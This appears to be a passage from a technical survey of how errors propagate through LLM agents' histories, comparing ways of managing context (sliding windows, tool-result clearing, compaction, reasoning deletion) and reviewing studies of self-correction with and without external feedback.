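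Their training experiments may help explain why thinking models resisted errors in the running sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, did little to protect small models from earlier errors in most tests. When the training prompts also contained planted mistakes, accuracy after wrong earlier answers was 43% higher than with ordinary training. Rewarding right answers may therefore not be enough if the training contexts contain no wrong ones. The models trained with planted mistakes still did not reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

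### A wrong value carried forward

A model can also carry a wrong value forward without making a new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured this by giving Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a line containing a running count of the records, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own lines stayed in the history.

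Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps on either of two machines. Serval then altered one of the model's lines, at about step 100, so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the altered number, and 16 to 20 steps later the count was still 10 too high. In another 20 runs, Serval made the same change but put a reminder of the exact count before each later message. All 20 returned to the right count within two steps.

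Under Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy metric, the steps after the alteration would count as correct, because the model added one each time. The ledger therefore shows that an error can propagate without self-conditioning. Serval points out that the result doesn't reveal the mechanism. The model may have treated the previous number as authoritative or simply continued a pattern.

Irrelevant text also disrupted the count. When Serval inserted a block of unrelated prose and invented codes before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. On one machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The block had much less effect on the code and the sum, which depend only on the current record. Their error rate was 0.58% with the block and 0.77% without it, although results from the other machine are compatible with an increase of up to about 60%.

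A list of the codes already seen helped the model recognize duplicates, but it also made the model's count wrong in all 20 runs. Adding retrieved records to an agent's context may therefore improve one part of its work and harm another, so a test that scores only one part could mislead the agent's designer.

Serval next tried to protect the count while inserting the irrelevant block before every message. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none with an exact reminder each time. With neutral text of the same length instead of the reminder, 19 runs went wrong. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 returned to the right count for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

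The reminders were always right because Serval's software calculated them. Ordinary software can do this for a count of records, but not for a judgment such as which of several bugs caused a crash. The experiments also used only one small, compressed model, without a thinking step, on one kind of task with instructions in French. Adding one to a count is easier than most of the updates that agents make.

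Not every late error in the ledger came from earlier ones. Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it. They still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, although this comparison rests on five late errors per machine. The later steps were also harder because the model had more codes to remember and some repeats were further apart.

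Long chains of dependent steps can go better than these results might suggest. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes running MD5, an algorithm that computes a checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls, and presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. According to Serval, the state of the calculation was carried explicitly in that test, and the error was in the number of the current round, which was left implicit. This fits the ledger result that a value is safer when the software repeatedly displays it.

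### Error propagation in realistic tasks

Propagation is harder to measure when an agent has many possible actions and no single right answer at each step. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33% in WebShop, a simulated online store, and 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistant work. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

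These percentages are weaker evidence than the planted errors, because an agent that cannot find the right product may repeat a bad search for lack of a better one.

Other studies find many inherited errors in newer agents. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests long data analyses and uses the term "cascade error" for a turn that is correct in itself but fails because an earlier intermediate result was wrong. Cascade errors were the largest group of failures specific to long runs, a category that made up 52% of all failures even for GPT-5.4. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that builds a database table but forgets to exclude deleted records, so every later analysis that uses the table gives inflated results. Rereading the later queries would not reveal the mistake, because each is correct.

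Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success fell sharply once tasks combined more than a few subtasks. The researchers attribute many of the failures to bad planning and forgotten instructions, as well as to accumulated errors, so the drop is not a measure of self-conditioning. Success would also fall with task length even if all errors were independent.

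### Tasks that arrive in pieces

An early mistake is especially likely when a user reveals a task gradually, because the model may answer before it has all the facts. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one of the originals, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60, which is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay needs and then supplies the facts one message at a time. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and will have to abandon that answer.

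Laban and Hayashi simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using another model to play the user. The tasks covered code, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were split across several messages. It was only about 5% lower when the model received the same pieces as a list in one message, so rewording the instructions accounts for little of the loss. The split version even gave the model an advantage, because the conversation ended successfully as soon as any attempt was correct.

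Most of the loss came from inconsistency between repeated runs. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared the scores at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The 90th-percentile score, a measure of what a model can do when things go well, fell by 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points without deliberate randomness in its word choice. The thinking models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions the user had never stated.

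Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the user's information. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
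| One piece per message, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and last rows. In both cases the final message contains the whole task, but scores are 14 to 18 points lower when a conversation comes before it. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because the user has just repeated the facts. Laban and Hayashi found that models attempted full answers too early and then relied too heavily on those attempts. The longer context may also have contributed, since this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the model's earlier replies.

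Newer models still lose accuracy in this kind of conversation. Laban's team retested the method on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also reports a loss with every document-search method it tested, partly because the search finds different documents when a question comes in pieces.

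Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies. They first repeated the test with five models and found that splitting the task lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. They then replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

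The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average loss. By this measure, most of the damage comes from something other than the content of the earlier replies. But the small average gain combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals probably come from chance differences between attempts. Scores rose by 0.223 on software commands but fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program often contains parts worth keeping.

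Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. On average, replacing a reply improved the score in 31.5% of cases, left it unchanged in 57.6% and lowered it in 10.8%. Whether a replacement helped was almost unrelated to how close the reply was to the end of the conversation.

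## Shortening, deleting and correcting the history of a run

If a run goes on long enough, its history fills the context window, and the software running the agent has to leave some of it out. Removing text can also stop an agent's mistakes from influencing its later steps, but it may delete information the agent still needs. Every method of shortening a history carries this risk, but the methods differ in what they discard and whether the agent can recover it.

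### Five ways to manage a history

The simplest method is to keep everything. In *Context engineering*, an Anthropic tutorial, He (2026) ran a research agent that compared eight organisms scientists use to study aging. The agent read four review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, wrote a note, read four more, wrote a second note, and then wrote its comparison. With the full history, the last call contained 335,279 tokens, 96% of them from the articles. A model with a 200,000-token context window could not have made the fourth of the five calls.

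A sliding window sends the model only its instructions and the most recent steps. It needs no extra model calls, but it discards old steps regardless of what they contain. If a user corrects the agent at step 3 and the window covers ten steps, the correction disappears at step 14.

A more selective method is to remove only old tool output. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that starts when the context passes 100,000 tokens and replaces all but the three most recent tool results with a short placeholder. Developers can change both numbers and exempt particular tools. The model's tool calls stay in the history, so it still has a record of which files it opened. In a small demonstration in He's tutorial, clearing two of three articles shortened the history from about 128,740 tokens to 43,060.

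The tutorial describes clearing as lossless because the agent can call the tool again, but this is true only if the second call returns the same result. If the agent has since edited a file, reading it again won't return the original text, and repeating a call that sent an email could send a second one. Clearing can also raise costs. Providers charge less for the start of a prompt when they have recently processed the same text, and changing an early tool result ends that discount for everything after it. Anthropic therefore lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time.

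Compaction replaces the history, or the older part of it, with a summary that a model writes. It shortens conversation and reasoning as well as tool output. In the aging example, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced everything before it. A search of the summary for six details found three main facts, such as the 18-day lifespan of a laboratory worm, but not three figures from the articles' appendix tables. This was only one summary, and short search strings such as "18" could have appeared in it for other reasons. The result still fits Du's warning that summaries lose rare details first.

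According to the tutorial, compaction halved the largest context, from 335,279 to 169,164 tokens. The second figure seems to leave out the call that produced the summary, in which the model had to read both batches of articles, about 330,000 tokens. Compaction can therefore come too late if the context has already outgrown the model's window. OpenAI warns developers that text sent to its separate compaction service must fit in that window.

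The prompt partly determines what a summary preserves. Anthropic's software development kit includes a default prompt that asks for the task, the current state, discoveries (including approaches that didn't work and why), next steps and the user's preferences. A developer's own prompt replaces this default completely. If it asks only for code snippets and technical decisions, the summary may omit the failed attempts without the developer noticing.

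Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends that the developer's software control when each summary is made, instead of relying on automatic compaction when the context reaches a set size. This also allows the software to keep the latest turns word for word. Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, likewise leaves the timing to the developer's own loop. The loop can wait until a subtask is finished, whereas a token limit may trigger compaction in the middle of one.

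OpenAI also offers both kinds of timing, but its service returns the compacted history encrypted, so developers can't check whether it includes a particular failure or instruction. Instead, they have to test whether the agent still behaves as if it remembers.

Finally, an agent can keep its state in a file or in a program's variables, as Serval did with the exact count in the ledger experiment. Anthropic's clearing service can warn the model before removing anything, so the model can first save what it needs in a notes file. Anthropic considers compaction less suitable for tasks that require exact values for many variables or precise recall of early details, and a file can store those values and details. However, a file contains only what was written to it, and a wrong entry remains until it is corrected.

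The companies have published few measurements of these tools. In 2025, Anthropic reported that context editing improved performance by 29% on an internal test of agents that search for information, and by 39% when combined with a notes file. In a web-search test of 100 turns, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. Some of the benefit can therefore come from having room to finish, so these results are weak evidence on whether clearing helps when there is already enough room.

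The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. *Compaction*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists similar options in the institute's software for testing agents: using the providers' own services, summarizing, removing tool results and reasoning, and trimming to a percentage of the input. Two tests of the same model may therefore give it different histories.

### Short windows and forgotten failures

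A sliding window can protect an agent from self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 12B on the running-sum task and found that the fewer recent turns they kept, the longer the model could continue successfully. A short window leaves fewer errors in the context for the model to imitate, but it doesn't correct a wrong total, since the model adds the next value to whatever total is there.

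This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. Sinha and colleagues warn that a fixed window suits only tasks without long-range dependencies. An agent looking for a bug needs to know which fixes have already failed, and it is more likely to try them again if they fall outside the window.

A comparison on more varied work shows that short windows can hurt performance. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, ran an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash on 40 tasks involving code, office work, security and the web. The agent scored 67.5 out of 100 with its full history, and 68.7, 62.1 and 56.4 with sliding windows of size 20, 10 and 5. The smallest window also used 56% more tokens than the full history, probably because the agent repeated work that was no longer in its window. Two versions of periodic summarizing scored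 60.5 and 70.2, so how a summary is set up may matter as much as whether there is one. With only 40 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### When a record of failure stops being useful

A failure's age is a poor guide to whether an agent still needs it in its history. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *When to Forget*, using a method they call RECAP. They used AgentCE-Bench, a set of planning tasks in which an agent fills a grid, such as a course timetable or a week of meals. The agent uses tools to look up candidates and check whether they satisfy the constraints.

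Chen and colleagues stopped a run at a chosen step and selected a block of failed attempts from its history. They restored the environment by replaying the recorded tool calls, then continued the run in three ways, keeping the block, replacing it with a summary based on a fixed template, or deleting it. The environment was identical at the start of each continuation, so any systematic difference in the outcome had to come from the history.

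In one run, Qwen3-8B was choosing courses and had made six failed checks for the same slot. Chen and colleagues tested the same block and the same summary at seven points in the run, with five random seeds for each treatment:

- At step 15, the model succeeded with all five seeds when the block was intact, and failed with all five when the software had compressed or deleted it.
- From step 17 onward, all three treatments succeeded, but compression used more tokens than keeping the block at every point tested through step 25.
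- At step 27, compression saved 1,908 tokens, or 8%. The model found a valid course in two steps with either the block or the summary, but took 12 steps without them and used 3.45 times as many tokens as with the block.

The summary still listed the rejected courses as invalid, so losing that information cannot explain the failure at step 15. Either the model needed some other detail from the original record, or the form of the record mattered.

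This was a single run, but a broader test suggests that such changes are common. In 38 of 39 tasks, the best treatment changed during the run. In that test, the block of failures could also change from one point to the next, so the changing environment was not the only possible cause.

Applying the same treatment every time did worse than keeping the failures. The table shows the continuations' success rates on held-out tasks. The figures in brackets are the average change in prompt tokens compared with keeping the block, counting only cases where both continuations succeeded.

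| Model | Keep | Always compress | Always drop | RECAP's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.3% | 81.5% (+9,488) | 73.0% (+11,605) | 94.7% (−11) |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 80.8% (+4,898) | 90.1% (+2,319) | 94.6% (−33) |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 89.1% (+4,716) | 91.3% (+1,703) | 97.5% (−801) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.9% | 67.7% (+22,191) | 72.6% (−1,835) | 73.9% (−183) |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 91.9% | 88.3% (−8,701) | 90.1% (−20,236) | 91.9% (−5,000) |

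Shortening the history made the rest of the run longer for the Qwen models. Each call began with less text, but the models used more tokens overall, possibly because they had to search again for the information they had lost. The comparison is somewhat biased toward keeping the failures, because Chen and colleagues included only tasks that the model had already solved with its full history.

The last column shows the results of RECAP's rule for choosing among the treatments. For each possible edit, one predictor estimates the risk r that the edit will lower success, and another estimates the share b of later tokens that it will save. Their inputs describe how the failures relate to the current state of the task, for example whether the agent has since resolved them. The rule takes the edit with the larger b and applies it only if

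r ≤ λ and b ≥ τ

Otherwise, it keeps the original text. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds λ and τ using separate tasks, requiring 95% confidence that at most 20% of tasks would contain a harmful edit and at most 20% would contain edits with no net saving.

The rule saves few tokens. On Qwen3-4B, it edited fewer than 5% of the histories and saved about 11 tokens per continuation, and success was slightly lower than with no edits. On Hunyuan-A13B, its best case, it cut prompt tokens by 2.13% overall without changing the success rate. These savings don't include the computation needed to run the rule. On Qwen3-14B, a simple rule based on a record's age saved slightly more with the same success rate. These results favor leaving recent failures unedited when the history fits in the context window.

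### When the environment still contains the error

A failure kept in the history can influence what the agent does next, so a developer may prefer to correct it. In the running sum, the wrong total existed only in the history, so correcting it there removed the error completely. But many agents also change things outside their history. If a calendar agent books a meeting for the wrong day, editing its history to show the right day leaves the wrong booking in the calendar.

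Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this situation on AgentCE-Bench. They took 319 runs, each stopped two-thirds of the way through, in which the agent had put a wrong value in the grid. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then continued each run for up to 24 steps. The grid was the same every time and still contained the wrong value, but the models received one of four histories.

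Pakhomov and colleagues scored the first three slots that were still empty or wrong at the handover. Recovery is the share of these slots that contained the right value at the end.

| History given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| The original, including the mistaken action | 50.1% |
| The original plus a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| The original plus a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value | 65.8% |
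| The mistaken action rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 percentage points over the empty note (95% confidence interval 12.5 to 18.0). Rewriting the action lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with the original (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 8.9). The model could see the correct value in both cases, so whether an edit helps depends on more than that value being present.

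The empty note is a control, since any new message might prompt a model to recheck its work. It was a user message with the same length and position as the truthful note, and it made no clear difference to recovery. Pakhomov and colleagues also padded the original and rewritten histories to the same length to rule out an effect of length.

Most of the truthful note's 15.2-point benefit, 11.6 points, came from the slot named in the note. In the 47 runs where that slot did not count toward the score, the note had no clear overall effect, lowering recovery by 10.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and raising it by 7.8 for GPT-5.5.

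#### Why the rewritten action might hurt

The rewritten history did worse than the original, which showed the wrong value. If models simply copied the values they saw, the opposite should have happened. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that a model may use its history to work out what remains to be done. On this explanation, the rewritten action marks the slot as finished, so the model doesn't return to it, while the truthful note shows that the slot still needs work.

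This explanation fits the loss at the rewritten slot, but that was only 2.3 of the 6.4 points. The other 4.1 points were lost at slots the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that loss.

A further experiment partly supported the map idea. It compared a claim of success about a slot that was correct with a similar claim about the wrong slot. When the claim matched the grid, models did 4.6 points better on slots that nobody had named or repaired. The experiment didn't give models the answers for those slots, so copying can't explain the gain. However, Pakhomov and colleagues could not complete the experiment as planned, and the result could also depend on the position of the slots or on how models divided their effort within the step limit.

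The source of the correction may also matter. The note came in a user message, while the rewritten value appeared in the agent's own action, and some older models notice errors more readily when the text seems to come from a user. Separating the effect of truth from the effect of source would require two more conditions, a false note and a truthful edit of the action. The step limit is a less likely explanation. Models with the rewritten history used all 24 steps more often, but the gap between the two edits was already 26 points after six steps, before the limit could have had much effect.

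In practice, someone must know the correct value to write the full note. In a separate test, a note containing only that value kept most of the benefit, but a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. An evaluator that can detect an error but not correct it may therefore help less than these results suggest.

Mismatches between a history and its environment also arise without editing. Pakhomov and colleagues took their test cases from a set of 1,350 runs. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of them, and 393 of those contained a wrong value that a tool message had confirmed as entered.

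#### True and false success messages

The second experiment varied the environment as well as the history. It used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent writes code to carry out a user's requests. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped 65 runs just after the agent had changed a database. They either kept the change or undid it, and independently gave the next model a message saying that the change had succeeded or failed. These are the shares of whole tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed:

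| Message in the history | Database change missing | Database change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

A success message lowered the completion rate by 16.9 points when it was false and raised it by 10.4 points when it was true. To measure how much the message's effect depends on the database, Pakhomov and colleagues subtract one effect from the other:

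(48.9 − 38.5) − (28.5 − 45.4) = 27.3 points

The 97.5% confidence interval is 14.2 to 41.5 points. The two truthful combinations gave similar results, at 45.4% and 48.9%. A false report of success therefore hurt the agent's performance much more than an honest report of failure, which made little difference.

The models did not rely on the messages completely. After a false success message, they repeated the request in 53% of continuations, compared with 10% after a true one, which suggests that they often detected the missing change. False failure messages caused duplicate changes. In tasks where the original change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of continuations after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. In a real app, that could mean a second payment or invitation.

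Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, bringing the total to eight. In seven of the eight, the message's effect depended on the database in the expected direction at the 95% confidence level, and six of them also met the 97.5% level. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which repeated the request more than half the time under every condition.

Part of the effect may come from differences between the messages other than whether they were true. The failure message stated that no application data had changed, while success messages sometimes included useful details such as an email's identifier. A similar test on AgentCE-Bench found a much smaller dependence of 3.9 points, clear for only one of the two models. Pakhomov and colleagues also edited single actions and messages rather than testing a complete compaction system. Still, a summary that reports unfinished work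 as done would create the same kind of mismatch, and the next model would have less of the original record to check it against.

### Deleting past reasoning

Thinking models add their reasoning to the history, where it can take up a lot of space, though their actions and results often record the same conclusions. Wang and colleagues tested whether old reasoning is safe to delete by removing it after each step and keeping every action and tool result.

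Their method splits the reasoning into blocks at blank lines. A second model, Qwen3.5 9B, then measures how predictable each token was from the text before it, using entropy:

h = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the second model gives to each possible next token v. Low entropy means the model was nearly certain what would come next, so the text probably added little. The software deletes the 80% of blocks with the lowest average entropy.

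The method raised the average score on 260 tasks from 69.9 to 71.8, but all of the gain came from security tasks, where the score rose from 47.8 to 70.7. Scores fell by 6.4 points on code, 4.2 on office work and 2.2 on web tasks. Compared with keeping the full history, the method scored higher on 102 tasks, the same on 76 and lower on 82.

Careful selection may not be necessary either. On a subset of 80 tasks, deleting all past reasoning scored 71.8 and used less than half as many tokens as the selective method, which scored 73.8. Keeping the full history scored 62.7.

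Deleting more did not always save more. Removing a random 10% of the reasoning tokens cut total input by 60.5%, but removing 20% cut it by only 44.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to small deletions that change the agent's next action and so the rest of the run. Ordinary variation between runs could also produce a similar pattern.

Wang and colleagues then examined when reasoning is still needed. When a plan, constraint or conclusion appeared only in the model's reasoning, the model later had to work something out again, reason further or change its plan 67.3% of the time. When the information was already in a file, code or a tool result, the rate was 36.2%. Harder tasks might account for part of that gap, but within the same task the difference was still 19.8 percentage points.

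Controlled deletions gave similar results. In one set of tests, the agent scored 0.872 whether it kept all of its reasoning or only the latest. Deleting only the latest reduced the score to 0.760, and deleting everything reduced it to 0.675. In another set, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, and clearing the reasoning that followed left the score unchanged at 0.759. When Wang and colleagues hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent ran another command and got the same error.

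A simple classifier may be able to detect when reasoning is still needed. Wang and colleagues trained one on a language model's internal activity at 265 points where they could delete reasoning. They then tested it on pairs of points from tasks it had not seen in training. In each pair, the agent had to reason or plan again after one point but not after the other, and the classifier correctly identified which was which about 84% of the time.

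### Choosing a method for each task

These experiments support different choices depending on where the information exists and whether the agent can recover it.

| Kind of task | How to manage the history |
|---|---|
| A run that fits comfortably in the window | Keep the full history, including failures |
| Counting or adding, where each step needs only the current state | Have a program calculate the state and show it at every step, with a short sliding window |
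| Reading many sources that the agent can open again | Save findings in a notes file, then clear old tool results |
| Debugging or searching among candidates | Keep failed attempts in full while the problem is open, and summarize them after the agent solves it |
| A long project whose decisions appear only in the conversation | Use compaction, but keep recent steps word for word and store the full transcript outside the context |
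| Bookings, payments and other actions that change the environment | Check the environment before reporting success, and leave a mistake visible with a truthful note until the agent has fixed it |
| Long reasoning between actions | Keep the latest reasoning, and delete older reasoning once its conclusions are in a file, code or a tool result |

One run often needs several of these methods. A programming agent can clear the text of files it has finished reading while keeping its record of failed fixes for an open bug. If it has deployed a faulty version, the history should show that until the agent replaces it. Developers can test such a combination before release by restoring saved runs at the same point and continuing them with and without the edits, as Chen and colleagues and Pakhomov and colleagues did. The test should count the tokens used in the rest of the run, because a shorter prompt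 can lead to a longer run.

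## Using feedback to correct earlier answers

Feedback is information about an answer the model has already given, such as a verdict, an error message or a critique. An agent that keeps both the answer and the feedback in its context can use them when it tries again. How much the next attempt improves depends on what the feedback contains, as the earlier evidence on error notes left in an agent's environment suggested. A note with the right value helped, but one that only identified the error had no clear effect.

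### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

To correct itself, a model has to detect that its answer is wrong, locate the mistake and fix it. When the calendar agent tried to invite fifteen guests, the error message showed that the booking had failed because it exceeded the guest limit, so the model only had to find an alternative.

| Part of self-correction | What memory can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
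|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A verdict or error message from an earlier attempt | The judgment that the answer is wrong |
| Locating | The steps that led to the answer, and any note that marks the faulty one | The comparison that shows which step is faulty |
| Repairing | Earlier attempts that failed, so that the model can avoid them | A better answer |

Memory lets an agent use feedback from one attempt in the next, but that feedback has to come from a test, person or model that judges the answer. Without it, a wrong answer in the history looks the same as a right one.

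Early research suggested that finding mistakes was the main difficulty. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models struggled to find logical mistakes even in clear-cut cases, but performed better on all five reasoning tasks when told where the mistake was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution even when given a correct solution for comparison.

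The three abilities don't always go together. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured them separately in three older models on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognized 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8% of them when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10.1% but corrected 29.1%, so it must often have reached the right answer by solving the problem again without identifying the mistake.

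Telling a model where its error is helps only if the location is correct. When Li had models locate their own errors and then use those locations as hints, the correction rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat improved from five corrections to eight, but it had made only 30 errors. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a separate detector marked the suspect words. A model corrected 19.9% of its errors with these marks, compared with 16.9% when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

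Models may locate errors better when they write their reasoning in separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models generate one step at a time. After a wrong answer, the model picked out the first faulty step, and the software deleted that step and everything after it. The model then continued from the last good step. When an outside check against the correct answer determined which solutions needed work, the method raised performance by 15 to 31%. It corrected 34% more wrong solutions than the same procedure applied to undivided reasoning. Both versions let the model try again, so extra attempts don't explain the difference. Samanta and colleagues identify the model's judgment of its own answers as the bottleneck when no outside check is available.

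Small models have trouble writing useful hints even when they are given the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong reasoning and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The models then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4%, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

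### The Reflexion loop

A widely cited design for learning from failed attempts is Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues introduced in *Reflexion* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The model attempts the task, and the software records the run.
2. An evaluator judges whether the run succeeded.
3. After a failure, a model reads the run, the verdict and any earlier reflections. It then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
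4. The software saves the reflection and resets the environment. It keeps only the last few reflections, usually one to three.
5. The model tries the task again with the reflections in its context.

The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts a run or the attempts run out. It is meant to turn a verdict, which contains very little information, into specific advice. If an agent searches the wrong room and wastes twenty steps there, the verdict is only "failed", but the reflection can identify the first wrong move. These reflections are used for further attempts at the same task, and keeping them for other tasks raises separate problems.

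Shinn and colleagues tested the loop on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Their evaluator was a rule that stopped a run if the agent repeated an action and got the same result more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. An agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round and finished 22 percentage points lower. Both agents could retry, so the reflections explain the difference better than the retries do.

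Shinn and colleagues also compared reflections with a simpler memory on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. Adding a written reflection improved accuracy by eight percentage points over keeping only the most recent attempt in the context.

### Without outside feedback

The evaluator for HotpotQA compared each answer with the correct one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that such a test is weak evidence about self-correction, because an agent in ordinary use doesn't have the correct answers. Using them also keeps the score from falling, since the software stops as soon as an answer is right and the model never has the chance to change it to a wrong one.

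Huang and colleagues compared correction with and without the answer key. Without the key, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again, up to twice, deciding for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With the answer key |
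|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Unaided review lowered accuracy in every case. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Some of the gains with the answer key also come from eliminating options, since a model told that its multiple-choice answer is wrong would improve even by guessing again.

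Some arithmetic shows why accurate models have the most to lose. Let a be the model's accuracy before the review, c the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and m the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − am

The review raises accuracy only if c/m is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before the review, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and m is the share of right answers it spoils. At 95.5% accuracy, c has to be more than 21 times m. At 50%, c only has to be greater than m. With an answer key, m is zero, so accuracy can't fall.

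Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier claims of success. First, correction uses several model calls, so it should be compared with a simpler method that uses the same number. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of a model reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Second, in a writing task that required the model to use certain words, earlier researchers had put fuller instructions in the feedback than in the original request. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

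### A benchmark with more positive results

A later benchmark found gains even without outside help. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared correction methods on seven datasets, averaging over several models. The unaided methods used only the model, and the aided ones could also use tools such as web search or code execution. These are the changes in percentage points from a plain prompt on four of the datasets:

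| Method | GPQA (graduate science) | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine: critique and rewrite, unaided | +22.1 | +5.3 | +6.7 | +1.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification: write and answer checking questions, unaided | +18.9 | +5.8 | +4.2 | −1.4 |
| Reflexion without tools | +0.7 | −18.8 | −10.1 | −16.1 |
| Reflexion with tools | +8.3 | +3.4 | +6.2 | +2.3 |

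Several differences help reconcile these gains with the earlier losses. The largest gain came on GPQA, where the plain prompt scored only 18.6%, so there were few right answers that correction could make wrong. GPQA in its usual form has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The lower score suggests the plain prompt was a weak baseline, a problem Huang and colleagues had warned about. On GSM8K, asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 5.5 points, as much as the unaided correction methods did. Some of the apparent self-correction may therefore come from reasoning more before the final answer.

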